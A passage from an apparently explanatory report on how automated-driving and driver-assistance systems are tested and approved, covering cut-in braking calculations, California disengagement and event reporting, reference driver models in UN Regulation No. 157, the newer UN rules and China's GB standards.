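By this formula, the cut-in requires only ordinary braking, but the formula leaves out reaction time and grip. If the vehicle under test does nothing for 1.15 seconds, the gap shrinks to 12.2 metres and the required deceleration doubles to 5.1 m/s². A car on packed snow cannot brake that hard.

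None of these measures would detect a car that avoids every collision by driving badly, for example by straddling two lanes. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises virtual scenario tests for concentrating on collision avoidance, and proposes a framework that also judges whether the driving is careful and competent.

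One way to measure driving performance is to count traffic violations. A simple count gives crossing a lane marking by a few centimetres the same weight as running a red light. It also needs exceptions, because a car may have to cross a marking to let an ambulance through. Another driver cutting in can also reduce the following distance below the legal minimum through no fault of the car behind. Two laboratories that define these exceptions differently can get different counts from the same recording.

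### Counting events over a fleet

Fleet measures divide the number of events by the distance driven. Crashes per million miles is the most direct, but serious crashes are too rare to judge a small fleet by. Companies and regulators therefore also count more frequent events, and disengagements were for years the best known of these.

A disengagement occurs when an automated system under test fails and switches off, or when the test driver takes over for safety. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report these events every year. The press used the reports to rank companies. The AppleInsider article *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* put Apple at about 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles, possibly the worst rate in the state. Apple had written to California's DMV to explain how it collected the data and why its number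 was so high.

Disengagement rates depend on a company's instructions to its drivers as well as on its software. Suppose two companies test identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over before every set of roadworks and the other tells them to wait until the car makes a mistake. The first company will report far more disengagements, although its testing is safer. Like crash rates, disengagement rates also depend on where the cars drive, and each company must judge which takeovers safety required. A company that wants a low count has an incentive to discourage its drivers from intervening, but a regulator should want the opposite.

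The reports were also incomplete. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they left out simulation, private roads, tests in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Waymo did not have to report disengagements for any miles under its deployment permit. The California DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

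They can still help researchers find out why systems fail. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used them this way, as a first step towards identifying the limits of current automated driving systems.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that abolish disengagement reports. Companies must now report their total mileage, their crashes and three other kinds of event:

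| Event | What counts | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

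Hard braking has the clearest definition, because anyone with the speed data can check it. The deceleration must exceed 5 m/s², and the car must lose a minimum amount of speed. Half a second at 5 m/s² reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s, which is too little, so braking just above the threshold has to last about 0.6 seconds to count. Slowing from motorway speed to a standstill at 4.9 m/s² does not count, because the deceleration never reaches the threshold.

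Counting hard stops is relevant to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. But a hard stop for a child counts the same as one for a shadow, and a collision without braking is not counted. Companies must name the type of object that appeared to trigger the braking, which should help separate necessary stops from false alarms.

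Companies have more discretion over what counts as a system failure. If a working system makes a poor decision and the test driver steps in, the company may argue that nothing malfunctioned. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* suggests a broader reading, because it lists construction, weather and the actions of other road users as causes, as well as software and hardware.

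The new definition of immobilisation also has a gap, because it excludes a car that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then drives off by itself. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights were out, but they later completed their trips. The new figures should be easier to compare than disengagements, but only between fleets that drive on similar roads and interpret "system failure" in the same way.

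### Indicators that test a safety case

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and safety performance indicators, which show whether the safety case's claims remain true. Each indicator sets a threshold for a measurement tied to a particular claim. A value beyond the threshold shows that something in the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

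For example, a manufacturer might assume in its safety case that cut-ins with a TTC below one second happen no more than once in 10,000 hours. If the fleet records five in the first 10,000 hours, the assumption is probably false, because a true rate of one per 10,000 hours would produce five or more only about 0.4% of the time. Even if the cars avoided all five collisions, the manufacturer has to revise the safety case, because it calculated the risk from a rate that was too low.

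UL 4600 leaves the thresholds for performance indicators to each manufacturer's safety argument. A company that breaches two of its thresholds is not necessarily less safe than one that breaches none, because the second company may have made vaguer claims.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, deals with assumptions about other road users. It lists which aspects of their behaviour a safety model has to put limits on, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves the values open. The effect of such a value is easy to see in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye. RSS calculates the following distance a car needs if it might accelerate at $a$ throughout its reaction time $\rho$ before braking at $b_e$, while the car ahead brakes at $b_o$:

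$$d_{\text{RSS}} = v_e\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_e + a\rho)^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}.$$

With the values that Mattas and colleagues chose (0.75 seconds, 3 m/s² for acceleration and 6 m/s² for both cars' braking), the safe distance for the cut-in above is 74 metres. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² instead, the distance rises to 79 metres. Two manufacturers could therefore state every assumption that IEEE 2846 requires and still arrive at different safe distances.

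SAE's documents mostly standardise terms and methods too. California took its definition of a system failure from SAE's J3016, which does not state how many failures are acceptable. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group under SAE, published a best practice on safety metrics in 2021. It recommends what to measure, including crashes, traffic violations and the distance kept from other road users, but leaves the acceptable values to developers.

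### The reference driver in UN Regulation No. 157

A regulator that wants a pass criterion has to choose numbers. Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe four ways to do so. The regulator can set an overall target such as a maximum crash rate, a target for results across a fixed set of scenarios, a rule for which situations a car must survive, or rules for how the car must drive. A crash-rate target most directly reflects what the public wants, but a manufacturer can hardly prove before sale that a car meets it. A rule about survivable situations is easy to test, but does not show how many crashes it will prevent.

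*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. (A newer regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving more widely.) The main criterion in No. 157 is that an active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, authorities may take guidance from two reference driver models, which are formulas for how a "competent and careful" human would react. An authority simulates the scenario with the model driving, and if the model avoids the collision, the automated car should too.

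In a cut-in, "performance model 1" works as follows:

1. A car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without causing concern. Once it goes further, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
2. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver begins to brake.
3. The driver treats the situation as dangerous only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking builds up evenly over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², on a road with good grip. The driver never steers to avoid the other car.

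"Performance model 2", which came later, is the Joint Research Centre's fuzzy safety model. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no threshold with a degree between 0 and 1, so this driver can brake gently for a mild risk. It first checks whether the other car's sideways movement would bring it into conflict with the vehicle under test before the latter has passed. If so, it calculates two degrees of danger. The proactive one, PFS, depends on whether the vehicle under test could still stop if the other car braked as hard as it could. The critical one, CFS, depends on whether it could still slow to the other car's current speed in time. The driver's braking is then

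$$b = \begin{cases} 4 \times \text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0,\\ 4 + 2 \times \text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0, \end{cases}$$

in m/s², after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum is 6. The regulation assumes that the other car can brake at 7 m/s², and it adds a safety distance of 2 metres. At 100 and 60 km/h, PFS starts to rise once the gap is below about 101 metres and reaches 1 at about 67 metres. Model 2 can therefore react long before model 1 would consider the situation dangerous, although its maximum braking is weaker.

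### One cut-in under different criteria

The cut-in with a 25-metre gap shows how much these numbers matter. Suppose the gap is 25 metres at the moment the other car leaves its normal zone, and the other car keeps its speed of 60 km/h. Model 1 then produces this sequence:

| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car leaves its normal zone | 25.0 m |
| 0.40 s | The driver has perceived the risk | 20.6 m |
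| 1.15 s | Braking begins | 12.2 m |
| 1.75 s | Braking reaches full strength | 6.0 m |
| 2.91 s | Both cars are travelling at 60 km/h | 0.9 m |

The driver avoids the collision by less than a metre. In general, a driver who begins to brake after a time $t_r$, and whose braking builds up over a time $t_b$ to a strength $a$, needs a gap of

$$d_{\min} = v_r\left(t_r + \frac{t_b}{2}\right) + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} - \frac{a\,t_b^2}{24},$$

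where $v_r$ is the closing speed. For model 1 this is 24.1 metres, of which the car covers more than half before it brakes. The regulation also allows slightly stronger braking, 0.85 g, once the two cars fully overlap, which could only widen the margin.

A slower and gentler driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and brakes at no more than 6 m/s², needs 30.2 metres and hits the other car at a closing speed of 28 km/h. An automated car that collided in this cut-in would fail by the standard of model 1 but not by that of the gentler driver, who would have crashed too.

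Even model 1 produces two different results, depending on how an analyst applies the 2-second limit. Mattas and colleagues use it to check whether hard braking may begin. The cut-in starts with a TTC of 2.25 seconds, which falls to 1.1 seconds by the time the driver is ready to brake, so the limit doesn't delay braking. If an analyst instead assumed that there was no danger to perceive until the TTC reached 2 seconds, the driver's reaction would start a quarter of a second later and the driver would crash.

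| Reference driver | What happens | A collision by the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, reaction starts when the other car leaves its zone | Avoids it by 0.9 m | Failure |
| Model 1, reaction starts at a TTC of 2 s | Hits it at 19 km/h | Excused |
| Model 2 (fuzzy) | Avoids it by about 2 m | Failure |
| Slower, gentler driver | Hits it at 28 km/h | Excused |

"Excused" refers only to the reference driver. Under the United Nations regulation, a system must also avoid any collision it safely can, and automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

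The main text of the regulation contains yet another criterion for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_r}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

with the closing speed in m/s and the TTC in seconds. This corresponds to a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². For a closing speed of 11.1 m/s the limit is 1.28 seconds, which looks much stricter than model 1. However, the regulation measures this TTC later, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking.

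The result therefore depends on how fast the other car moves sideways. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide moves almost 0.8 metres sideways between leaving its normal zone and reaching that point. At 1 m/s, about 1.5 seconds remain when it gets there, and the system must avoid the collision. At 0.7 m/s, only 1.1 seconds remain, and under the formula the system does not have to avoid the collision, even though a slow drift gives an attentive driver more warning than a quick swerve.

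### How the models compare with human drivers

Mattas and colleagues compared four models with real drivers in HighD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They picked out 99 severe cut-ins, all with a time to collision (TTC) of 5 seconds or less at some point. The recordings contain no crashes, so a good reference driver should avoid a collision in every cut-in. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes and counted any braking by a model as a false alarm.

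| Model | Cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable (of 99) | False alarms (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the regulation's main text | 14 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

In every cut-in that model 1 or the formula classed as unpreventable, the real driver had braked at no more than 3 m/s². These drivers anticipated the cut-in and slowed down early, whereas both criteria assume no braking until there is an emergency. A regulator that relied on either would excuse automated cars for crashes that ordinary drivers avoid easily.

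The fuzzy model made the most false alarms, in 6.5% of the pairs. Its braking was mostly mild, though, and real drivers slowed at least briefly in 78% of the pairs, for whatever reason. RSS braked less often but much harder. In some simulated cut-ins it caused a collision by braking when the car would have passed safely at a constant speed.

The comparison favours the fuzzy model because its developers ran the test and because recordings without crashes cannot show whether a model avoids collisions that real drivers don't. The tested versions also differ from the regulation's. Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking at 3 m/s² instead of the regulation's 4 m/s², so at 100 km/h behind a car travelling at 60 km/h, their fuzzy model starts to react at a gap of about 134 metres instead of 101. The regulation's version should therefore cause fewer false alarms.

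In their description of model 1, the driver perceives a cut-in after the other car has moved a further 0.72 metres sideways, while the regulation specifies 0.4 seconds. These are equivalent only when the other car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At half that speed, the driver perceives the risk 0.4 seconds later than the regulation specifies and crashes in the 25-metre cut-in. This may explain some of model 1's nine errors.

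The models' results differed much less in the regulation's other two scenarios, in which the car ahead brakes suddenly or swerves away, revealing a stationary obstacle. A driver cannot anticipate a hidden obstacle, so the results in that scenario depend mainly on reaction time and braking strength.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used more dangerous events. They selected 38 near-crashes from 685 cut-ins in a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving and reconstructed them from video. They then removed the human driver's braking from each event and simulated the event with each of the regulation's models driving instead, while the other car followed its recorded path.

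Model 1 reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and the median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three, all of which involved a car that moved sideways quickly. Model 1 uses only the other car's position, not its sideways speed, and its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation.

The fuzzy model had no crashes. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events the lead was more than two seconds, and once the model braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues concluded that model 1 does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is supposed to, and that the fuzzy model may be too sensitive to small sideways movements.

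The result for model 1 is less certain than it looks. All 38 events were near-crashes, so the sample included only events in which the human driver avoided a crash. Including crashes would have made the human drivers look worse. In 14 events there would have been no collision even if nobody had braked. Model 1 crashed in three of the other 24, or 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 32%. Olleja and colleagues also excluded events in which the human steered away or was distracted.

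However, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the sample is closer to average or below-average drivers than to careful ones. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should have reacted earlier than these drivers, but it reacted half a second later. Both studies also found the same weakness in model 1, even though their data were very different.

A driver model that brakes too early sets a higher standard for automated cars than the human one the regulation describes. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the next lane and swerves into it two seconds later. A model that slows at the first drift avoids the collision, so the regulator classes the collision as preventable, although a careful human might reasonably have ignored the drift and crashed. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes careful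 driving (timely awareness of risk) from competent driving (skill in critical situations), and warns that a reference driver who is too careful would make automated cars less useful. A stricter standard may still be justified if the regulator wants automated cars to outperform humans, but the regulator should then say so openly.

Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to the models, such as the other car's sideways speed, and checking both crash avoidance and the timing of braking against near-crashes and crashes. Until then, whether a car passes can depend on which model an authority uses. Model 2, the fuzzy model, avoided a crash in all three events in which model 1 crashed. If two manufacturers' cars collided in one of those events, an authority using model 1 would excuse the first car, and an authority using model 2 would fail the second under the same regulation.

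## What regulators require every manufacturer to test

Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping systems and gives authorities formulas for judging them. Two newer United Nations instruments cover automated driving far more broadly but contain fewer numerical criteria. China, by contrast, has added a common set of test scenarios to its mandatory standard. In both cases every manufacturer faces the same requirements, but two manufacturers can meet them by passing quite different tests.

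### The United Nations rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. The two texts are very similar but belong to different treaties. No. 185 is for countries with type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle model before sale and other member countries recognise its decision. No. 26 is a model for countries to adapt into their own law, including countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

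UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. But No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months to object to the text, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July.

Manufacturers' three main duties are to run a safety management system (audited procedures for finding and controlling risks over the product's life), write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after sale, reporting safety-relevant events to the authorities. In March 2026 the co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

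The requirements for driving behaviour are therefore written in words rather than as numerical limits. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft of No. 26 set no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

The manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios, because it defines the ODD and selects the evidence for the safety case. A separate guidance document explains how to apply the rules but adds no obligations. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed several passages for this document, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. One passage, on testing the system's fallback response, encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and to justify the total number, but it drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

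Another passage lets a manufacturer show coverage through four items and the links between them: the operating environment, the behaviours the system must master, the categories of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of the four is enough by itself. The list is sensible and would stop a manufacturer from relying on a single flattering percentage. But it doesn't specify the tags, the bins or a minimum percentage. It also leaves out parameter values, so a manufacturer could address all four items and still test only gentle cut-ins, unless the assessor objected.

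The authority's own tests are called confirmatory tests. Under the Commission's proposal, the assessor selects scenarios that suit the system, its ODD and its safety case, and may draw on the manufacturer's safety claims. The tests may take place in simulation, and may cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. A test outside the ODD can show, for instance, whether a system designed for dry roads does not start in heavy rain.

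Suppose one manufacturer claims that its car can handle cut-ins at a gap of 15 metres, while another claims only 25 metres at the same speeds. An assessor who tests each car at its claimed limit will give the first manufacturer the harder test. The assessor can still reject the second claim as too modest for motorway traffic, but that is a judgement, and an assessor in another country may disagree.

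A collision during testing need not end an application either. SAE proposed that the manufacturer investigate the cause and, if the automated system contributed, show how it has corrected the problem before approval. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but a British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers explain how they apply that standard, with or without a reference driver model. That choice can determine whether a collision counts as a failure, as the two models in Regulation No. 157 show.

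The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted the guidance in September 2026, and a revised version went to the World Forum in November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial online guide. The final wording may therefore differ from these proposals.

### China's standard for Levels 3 and 4

China's GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, except automated parking. It shares much with the UN rules, which China helped to draft. The manufacturer must show that it can manage safety from design to use on the road, submit a safety file, and run its own tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver.

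The main addition is what the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology calls a unified system of standard test scenarios. Independent laboratories will perform confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), which carries the ministry's account. They will follow three existing national standards, one for each setting, that were only recommendations until now.

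The ministry's account gives no number of scenarios, no number of repetitions and no pass rule. The track standard, GB/T 41798-2022, offers a guide to all three. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles*, count 30 situations in six groups, though they name only 29:

| Group | Situations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
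| Signs and signals | 6 | Speed limits, traffic lights |
| Road features and obstacles | 9 | Tunnels, toll stations, roadworks |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 3 | A pedestrian on a crossing |
| Surrounding vehicles | 5 | A cut-in, an oncoming car in the lane |
| Emergencies | 4 | A car ahead braking hard |
| Stopping | 3 | Bus stops |

Further tests cover the handover to a human and the fallback when the system cannot continue. The laboratory runs each test three times, and the car must pass all three. A car fails if it hits roadside infrastructure, drives over a solid line, ignores lane arrows, uses its lights incorrectly or does not keep to the specified speed. Each situation also has its own requirements. These rules presumably also apply under GB 44721, unless its mandatory text replaces them.

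If each situation is tested once, a car designed for every kind of road needs about 90 runs. Three of those runs are cut-ins, compared with 10,000 variants in Menzel's example. Under the track standard, laboratories select tests according to where the car is meant to drive, so a motorway system has fewer tests to pass than a robotaxi.

Feng and colleagues point out other gaps. The standard requires a road surface with good grip, which excludes gravel, mud, standing water and snow. The dummies and vehicles represent mass-produced cars, bicycles and motorcycles, but nothing like a herd of cattle on a country road. Laboratories do not have to record how far the car stayed from other road users, so near misses and wide margins both count as passes. Feng and colleagues conclude that no such list can be exhaustive and that passing it cannot guarantee a car will cope with all complex traffic.

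China may soon add another common test. The government published a draft method in September 2026 for checking whether automated cars obey traffic rules, and a draft revision of the road traffic law would make such a test compulsory before a model goes on sale.

### The driver assistance standard in detail

China's standard for Level 2 driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have such a system, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The article's summary of the final standard lists separate requirements for basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, which are evaluated through track tests, road trials and a review of documents.

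The summary omits the number of runs, the test speeds, the length of the road trials and the rule on emergency braking. Those details come from the September 2025 draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), and its explanatory note, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The final standard may differ. The text was still changing in mid-2025, when 64 organisations sent 1,764 comments on an earlier version.

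The draft requires the laboratory to run each track test of a navigation-assisted system once. A single run gives little evidence of how often a car would fail, and the same ministry's standard for automated cars relies on a track method with three runs. In most of the tests, the laboratory sets the system to the highest speed the driver can select on that type of road. According to the note, this checks whether the system's abilities match the speeds at which it can be switched on.

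In the main collision tests, the driver assistance system must be active and the car must not hit anything, although one test also accepts a collision at a speed reduced to a safe level. The car's other emergency functions stay in their default state, and the car still passes if automatic emergency braking prevents the collision. A car that detects a row of cones at 100 metres and slows down smoothly would therefore get the same pass as one that doesn't react until its emergency brakes engage at the last moment. The second car's driver assistance system did nothing to avoid the cones, and braking that late could cause a rear-end collision in real traffic.

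This rule is defensible because the draft requires every car with driver assistance to have emergency braking, so the test measures the protection that people in and around the car will get. But the test then covers the whole car, so a buyer cannot tell from the result which driver assistance system is better unless the laboratory also reports which function did the braking.

The road trials last 72 hours for each type of road on which the system works. The draft treats motorways and urban expressways as one type and all other roads as a second, so a system that works on both needs 144 hours. At two cut-ins an hour, 72 hours of motorway driving would include fewer than 150 cut-ins, most of them mild. That is enough to expose a system that regularly annoys or frightens its driver, but not one with a rare and dangerous fault.

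The manufacturer's documents also influence the result of the road trials. The draft distinguishes what a system must do from what it must aim to do, such as obeying traffic rules and not braking hard without cause. If the car falls short during a road trial because of outside circumstances, the laboratory consults the manufacturer's documents to decide whether it complied. For example, a car that starts to cross a lane marking when another vehicle suddenly enters the target lane does not automatically fail.

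Other requirements are the same for every navigation-assisted system, so their results are much easier to compare. The system must warn drivers within 5 seconds of their looking away from the road, at any speed above 10 km/h. Before changing lanes, it must check that a vehicle approaching from behind could end up at least one second behind without braking harder than 3 m/s².

### Two cars with different top speeds

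Testing at the highest selectable speed makes sense for approval but causes trouble for comparison. Suppose two cars have identical sensors, software and brakes. Each detects a stationary obstacle at 80 metres, starts braking half a second later and brakes at 6 m/s². The only difference is that car A lets the driver select up to 120 km/h on motorways, while car B stops at 80 km/h. The distance each needs is

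$$d = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6},$$

with $v$ in m/s.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Test speed | 120 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Distance travelled before braking | 17 m | 11 m |
| Braking distance | 93 m | 41 m |
| Total distance needed | 109 m | 52 m |
| Result with 80 m available | Hits the obstacle at about 67 km/h | Stops 28 m short |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

Car A fails and car B passes, although they would perform identically at every speed within both cars' limits. With 80 metres available, car A's manufacturer could make it pass without better sensors by lowering its maximum speed to 100 km/h.

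That would improve safety, because drivers could no longer use the system at speeds it cannot handle. The draft also limits how far a manufacturer can exploit the rule by capping the selectable speed at the highest legal limit on the roads concerned. In a separate test, the car must reach at least 90% of the selectable maximum, so a manufacturer could not advertise 120 km/h for a system that only drives at 90 km/h.

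The verdicts still don't show which car is better. Suppose a third car detects the obstacle at 120 metres and passes at 120 km/h. It is better than car B at every shared speed, but both cars receive the same verdict. A pass at the top speed also doesn't prove that a car with separate low-speed software is safe at lower speeds. A fair comparison would need at least one run at a speed that every car's system supports, such as 80 km/h, with the faster runs reported separately.

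Speed is only one of the limits that a manufacturer sets for itself. In the draft, several others also change the tests:

| What the manufacturer decides | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|
| Highest selectable speed | Sets the speed of most track tests |
| Lowest selectable speed | Helps set the speed in tests with another vehicle |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | Sets the speed and sharpness of the bends |
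| Types of road | Adds 72 hours of road trials for each |
| Optional functions, such as roundabouts | Adds tests that other cars skip |

As with top speed, the difficulty of the bend test depends on the car's declared limit, in this case for sideways acceleration. This acceleration is $v^2/r$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $r$ is the radius of the bend. For a car with a declared limit of 2 m/s², the explanatory note suggests a bend that produces 1.6 to 1.8 m/s², such as one with a radius of 500 metres at 105 km/h. In the same proportion, a car with the maximum permitted limit of 3 m/s² would face 2.4 to 2.7 m/s², which requires a radius of roughly 315 to 355 metres at that speed. Both cars pass if they don't cross the lane marking, even though the second takes a much sharper bend.

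Optional functions work against the more ambitious manufacturer in another way. A system that works on ordinary roads must at least be able to drive straight across a junction. If it cannot turn at junctions or use roundabouts, the laboratory skips those tests, so it has fewer chances to fail than a system that can.

The same difficulty is greater for automated driving systems, because their ODDs differ in weather, light and traffic as well as speed. Neither the UN rules nor China's can eliminate it entirely.

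### Fixed tests or a safety case

Supporters of fixed tests argue that a rule should mean the same thing for everyone. If every car faces the same cut-in at the same speeds and gap, another laboratory can check the result, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to achieve. A small authority can also run a fixed test without the expertise needed to judge a safety case of several thousand pages.

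The usual objection to fixed tests is that manufacturers can train for them, for instance by adjusting the software until the car stops for a dummy that always steps out at the same place and speed. A laboratory can make this harder by publishing only the range for each test value and choosing the exact values at random on the day of the test. But with only one or three runs per situation, one car might get an easy cut-in and its rival a hard one. Secret values work well only if the laboratory runs many tests or uses the same values for every car in a given year.

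China combines the fixed tests with road trials, simulation and a review of the safety file. This makes it harder for a car that does well only on the fixed tests to win approval. However, the review depends on judgement and on documents the manufacturer writes, so approvals become less comparable as the review counts for more.

The argument for a safety case is that a driverless lorry on a motorway and a shuttle in a city centre have few hazards in common, and that any list of hazards written in 2026 will omit some that nobody has yet met. With a safety case, the manufacturer must identify the hazards of its own system, including those no regulator would have thought of, and revise its safety case when events on the road contradict it. Waymo's repeated entries into closed motorway lanes show why revision matters, since a one-off test with a standard row of cones might well have missed the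 layouts that caused them.

Critics reply that the manufacturer in effect sets its own test, because it chooses the scenarios, the measure of coverage and the method for comparing its system with a human driver. It also knows more about the system than the assessor does, and two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. These concerns matter more under No. 185 than they would in a purely national scheme, because other countries recognise the approval. In answer to a question from Switzerland, the United Kingdom explained that a clause on the competence of approval authorities applied only to the authority granting an approval, not to the countries receiving it. A manufacturer could therefore look for a lenient authority, although there is no evidence yet that any has done so.

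The guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) aims, among other things, to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules, but nobody has to follow the guidance. For example, it mentions ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for competent laboratories, as a useful reference, but under the Commission's proposal laboratories need no accreditation.

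Monitoring after sale may do more to make manufacturers' results comparable than anything in the approval process. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. If all manufacturers counted events the same way and reported mileage and road type, regulators could compare fleets directly. But thresholds are hard to agree on. Two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, warned that the sudden-deceleration trigger in lorries' data recorders is an unreliable sign of a crash and would activate too often.

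The two approaches overlap, since China also requires a safety file and the UN rules also allow the authority to test. They differ mainly in who chooses the final tests. The safety case is better for deciding whether a particular system is fit for sale, because it can address that system's own hazards. Ranking manufacturers requires some fixed tests, and even these allow comparison only where the declared limits overlap. As of early December 2026, there was no record of which approach leads to safer cars, because neither No. 185 nor the two Chinese standards had taken effect.

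The UN rules may also become more specific. In November 2026, China, the United States, the European Union and four other parties asked for permission to prepare amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

### What the public can see

Fixed tests would help outsiders compare manufacturers only if someone published the results. Neither UN News' report on the UN rules nor the Chinese ministry's account of GB 44721 mentions a duty to publish a car's test scenarios or results. Under the UN rules, manufacturers report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Under the Chinese driver assistance draft, they submit summaries of their safety analysis to the laboratory and keep the detailed versions available for inspection.

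Usually, only the approval itself becomes public. In 2025, for instance, China conditionally approved two Level 3 models (Tang and Zhou, 2026, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*). An approval does not show whether a car avoided a collision by 30 metres or by one, or whether it failed at first and passed after a software change. Publishing the declared limits, the test speeds and the smallest distance to a collision would answer most of these questions without exposing the software. For now, buyers who want to compare driver assistance systems must rely mainly on consumer ratings.

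### The United States and the United Kingdom

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority tests a model before it goes on sale. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and fixed tests meet that requirement much more easily than a safety case does. Sidley wrote in early 2026 that the country had no federal regulation for automated driving systems and would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's powers over these vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. Until Congress passes such a law, an American manufacturer may write a safety case to satisfy foreign regulators yet face no equivalent federal requirement.

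The United Kingdom is closer to the UN approach and has helped write the UN guidance. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If British regulators also use the Safety Pool library for approvals, as the University of Warwick expects, they could draw scenarios for different manufacturers from the same collection. The results would be comparable only if the regulators also fixed the scenarios' parameter values.

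## Whether the same test gives the same result twice

Fixed parameter values make results comparable only if repeated runs of a test give roughly the same result. Suppose a laboratory runs a cut-in five times with one car and measures smallest gaps of 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 metres. The test has good repeatability, which means agreement when the same laboratory repeats the same test on the same vehicle. A second laboratory tests the same car on its own track and measures gaps of 0.5 to 1.0 metres. Its repeatability is just as good, but the test's reproducibility (agreement between laboratories, tracks or simulators) is poor. If the pass criterion is a gap of at least 1.5 metres, the car passes every run at the first laboratory and fails every run at the second. If two manufacturers sent identical cars to different laboratories, the one that used the first would appear to have the better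 car.

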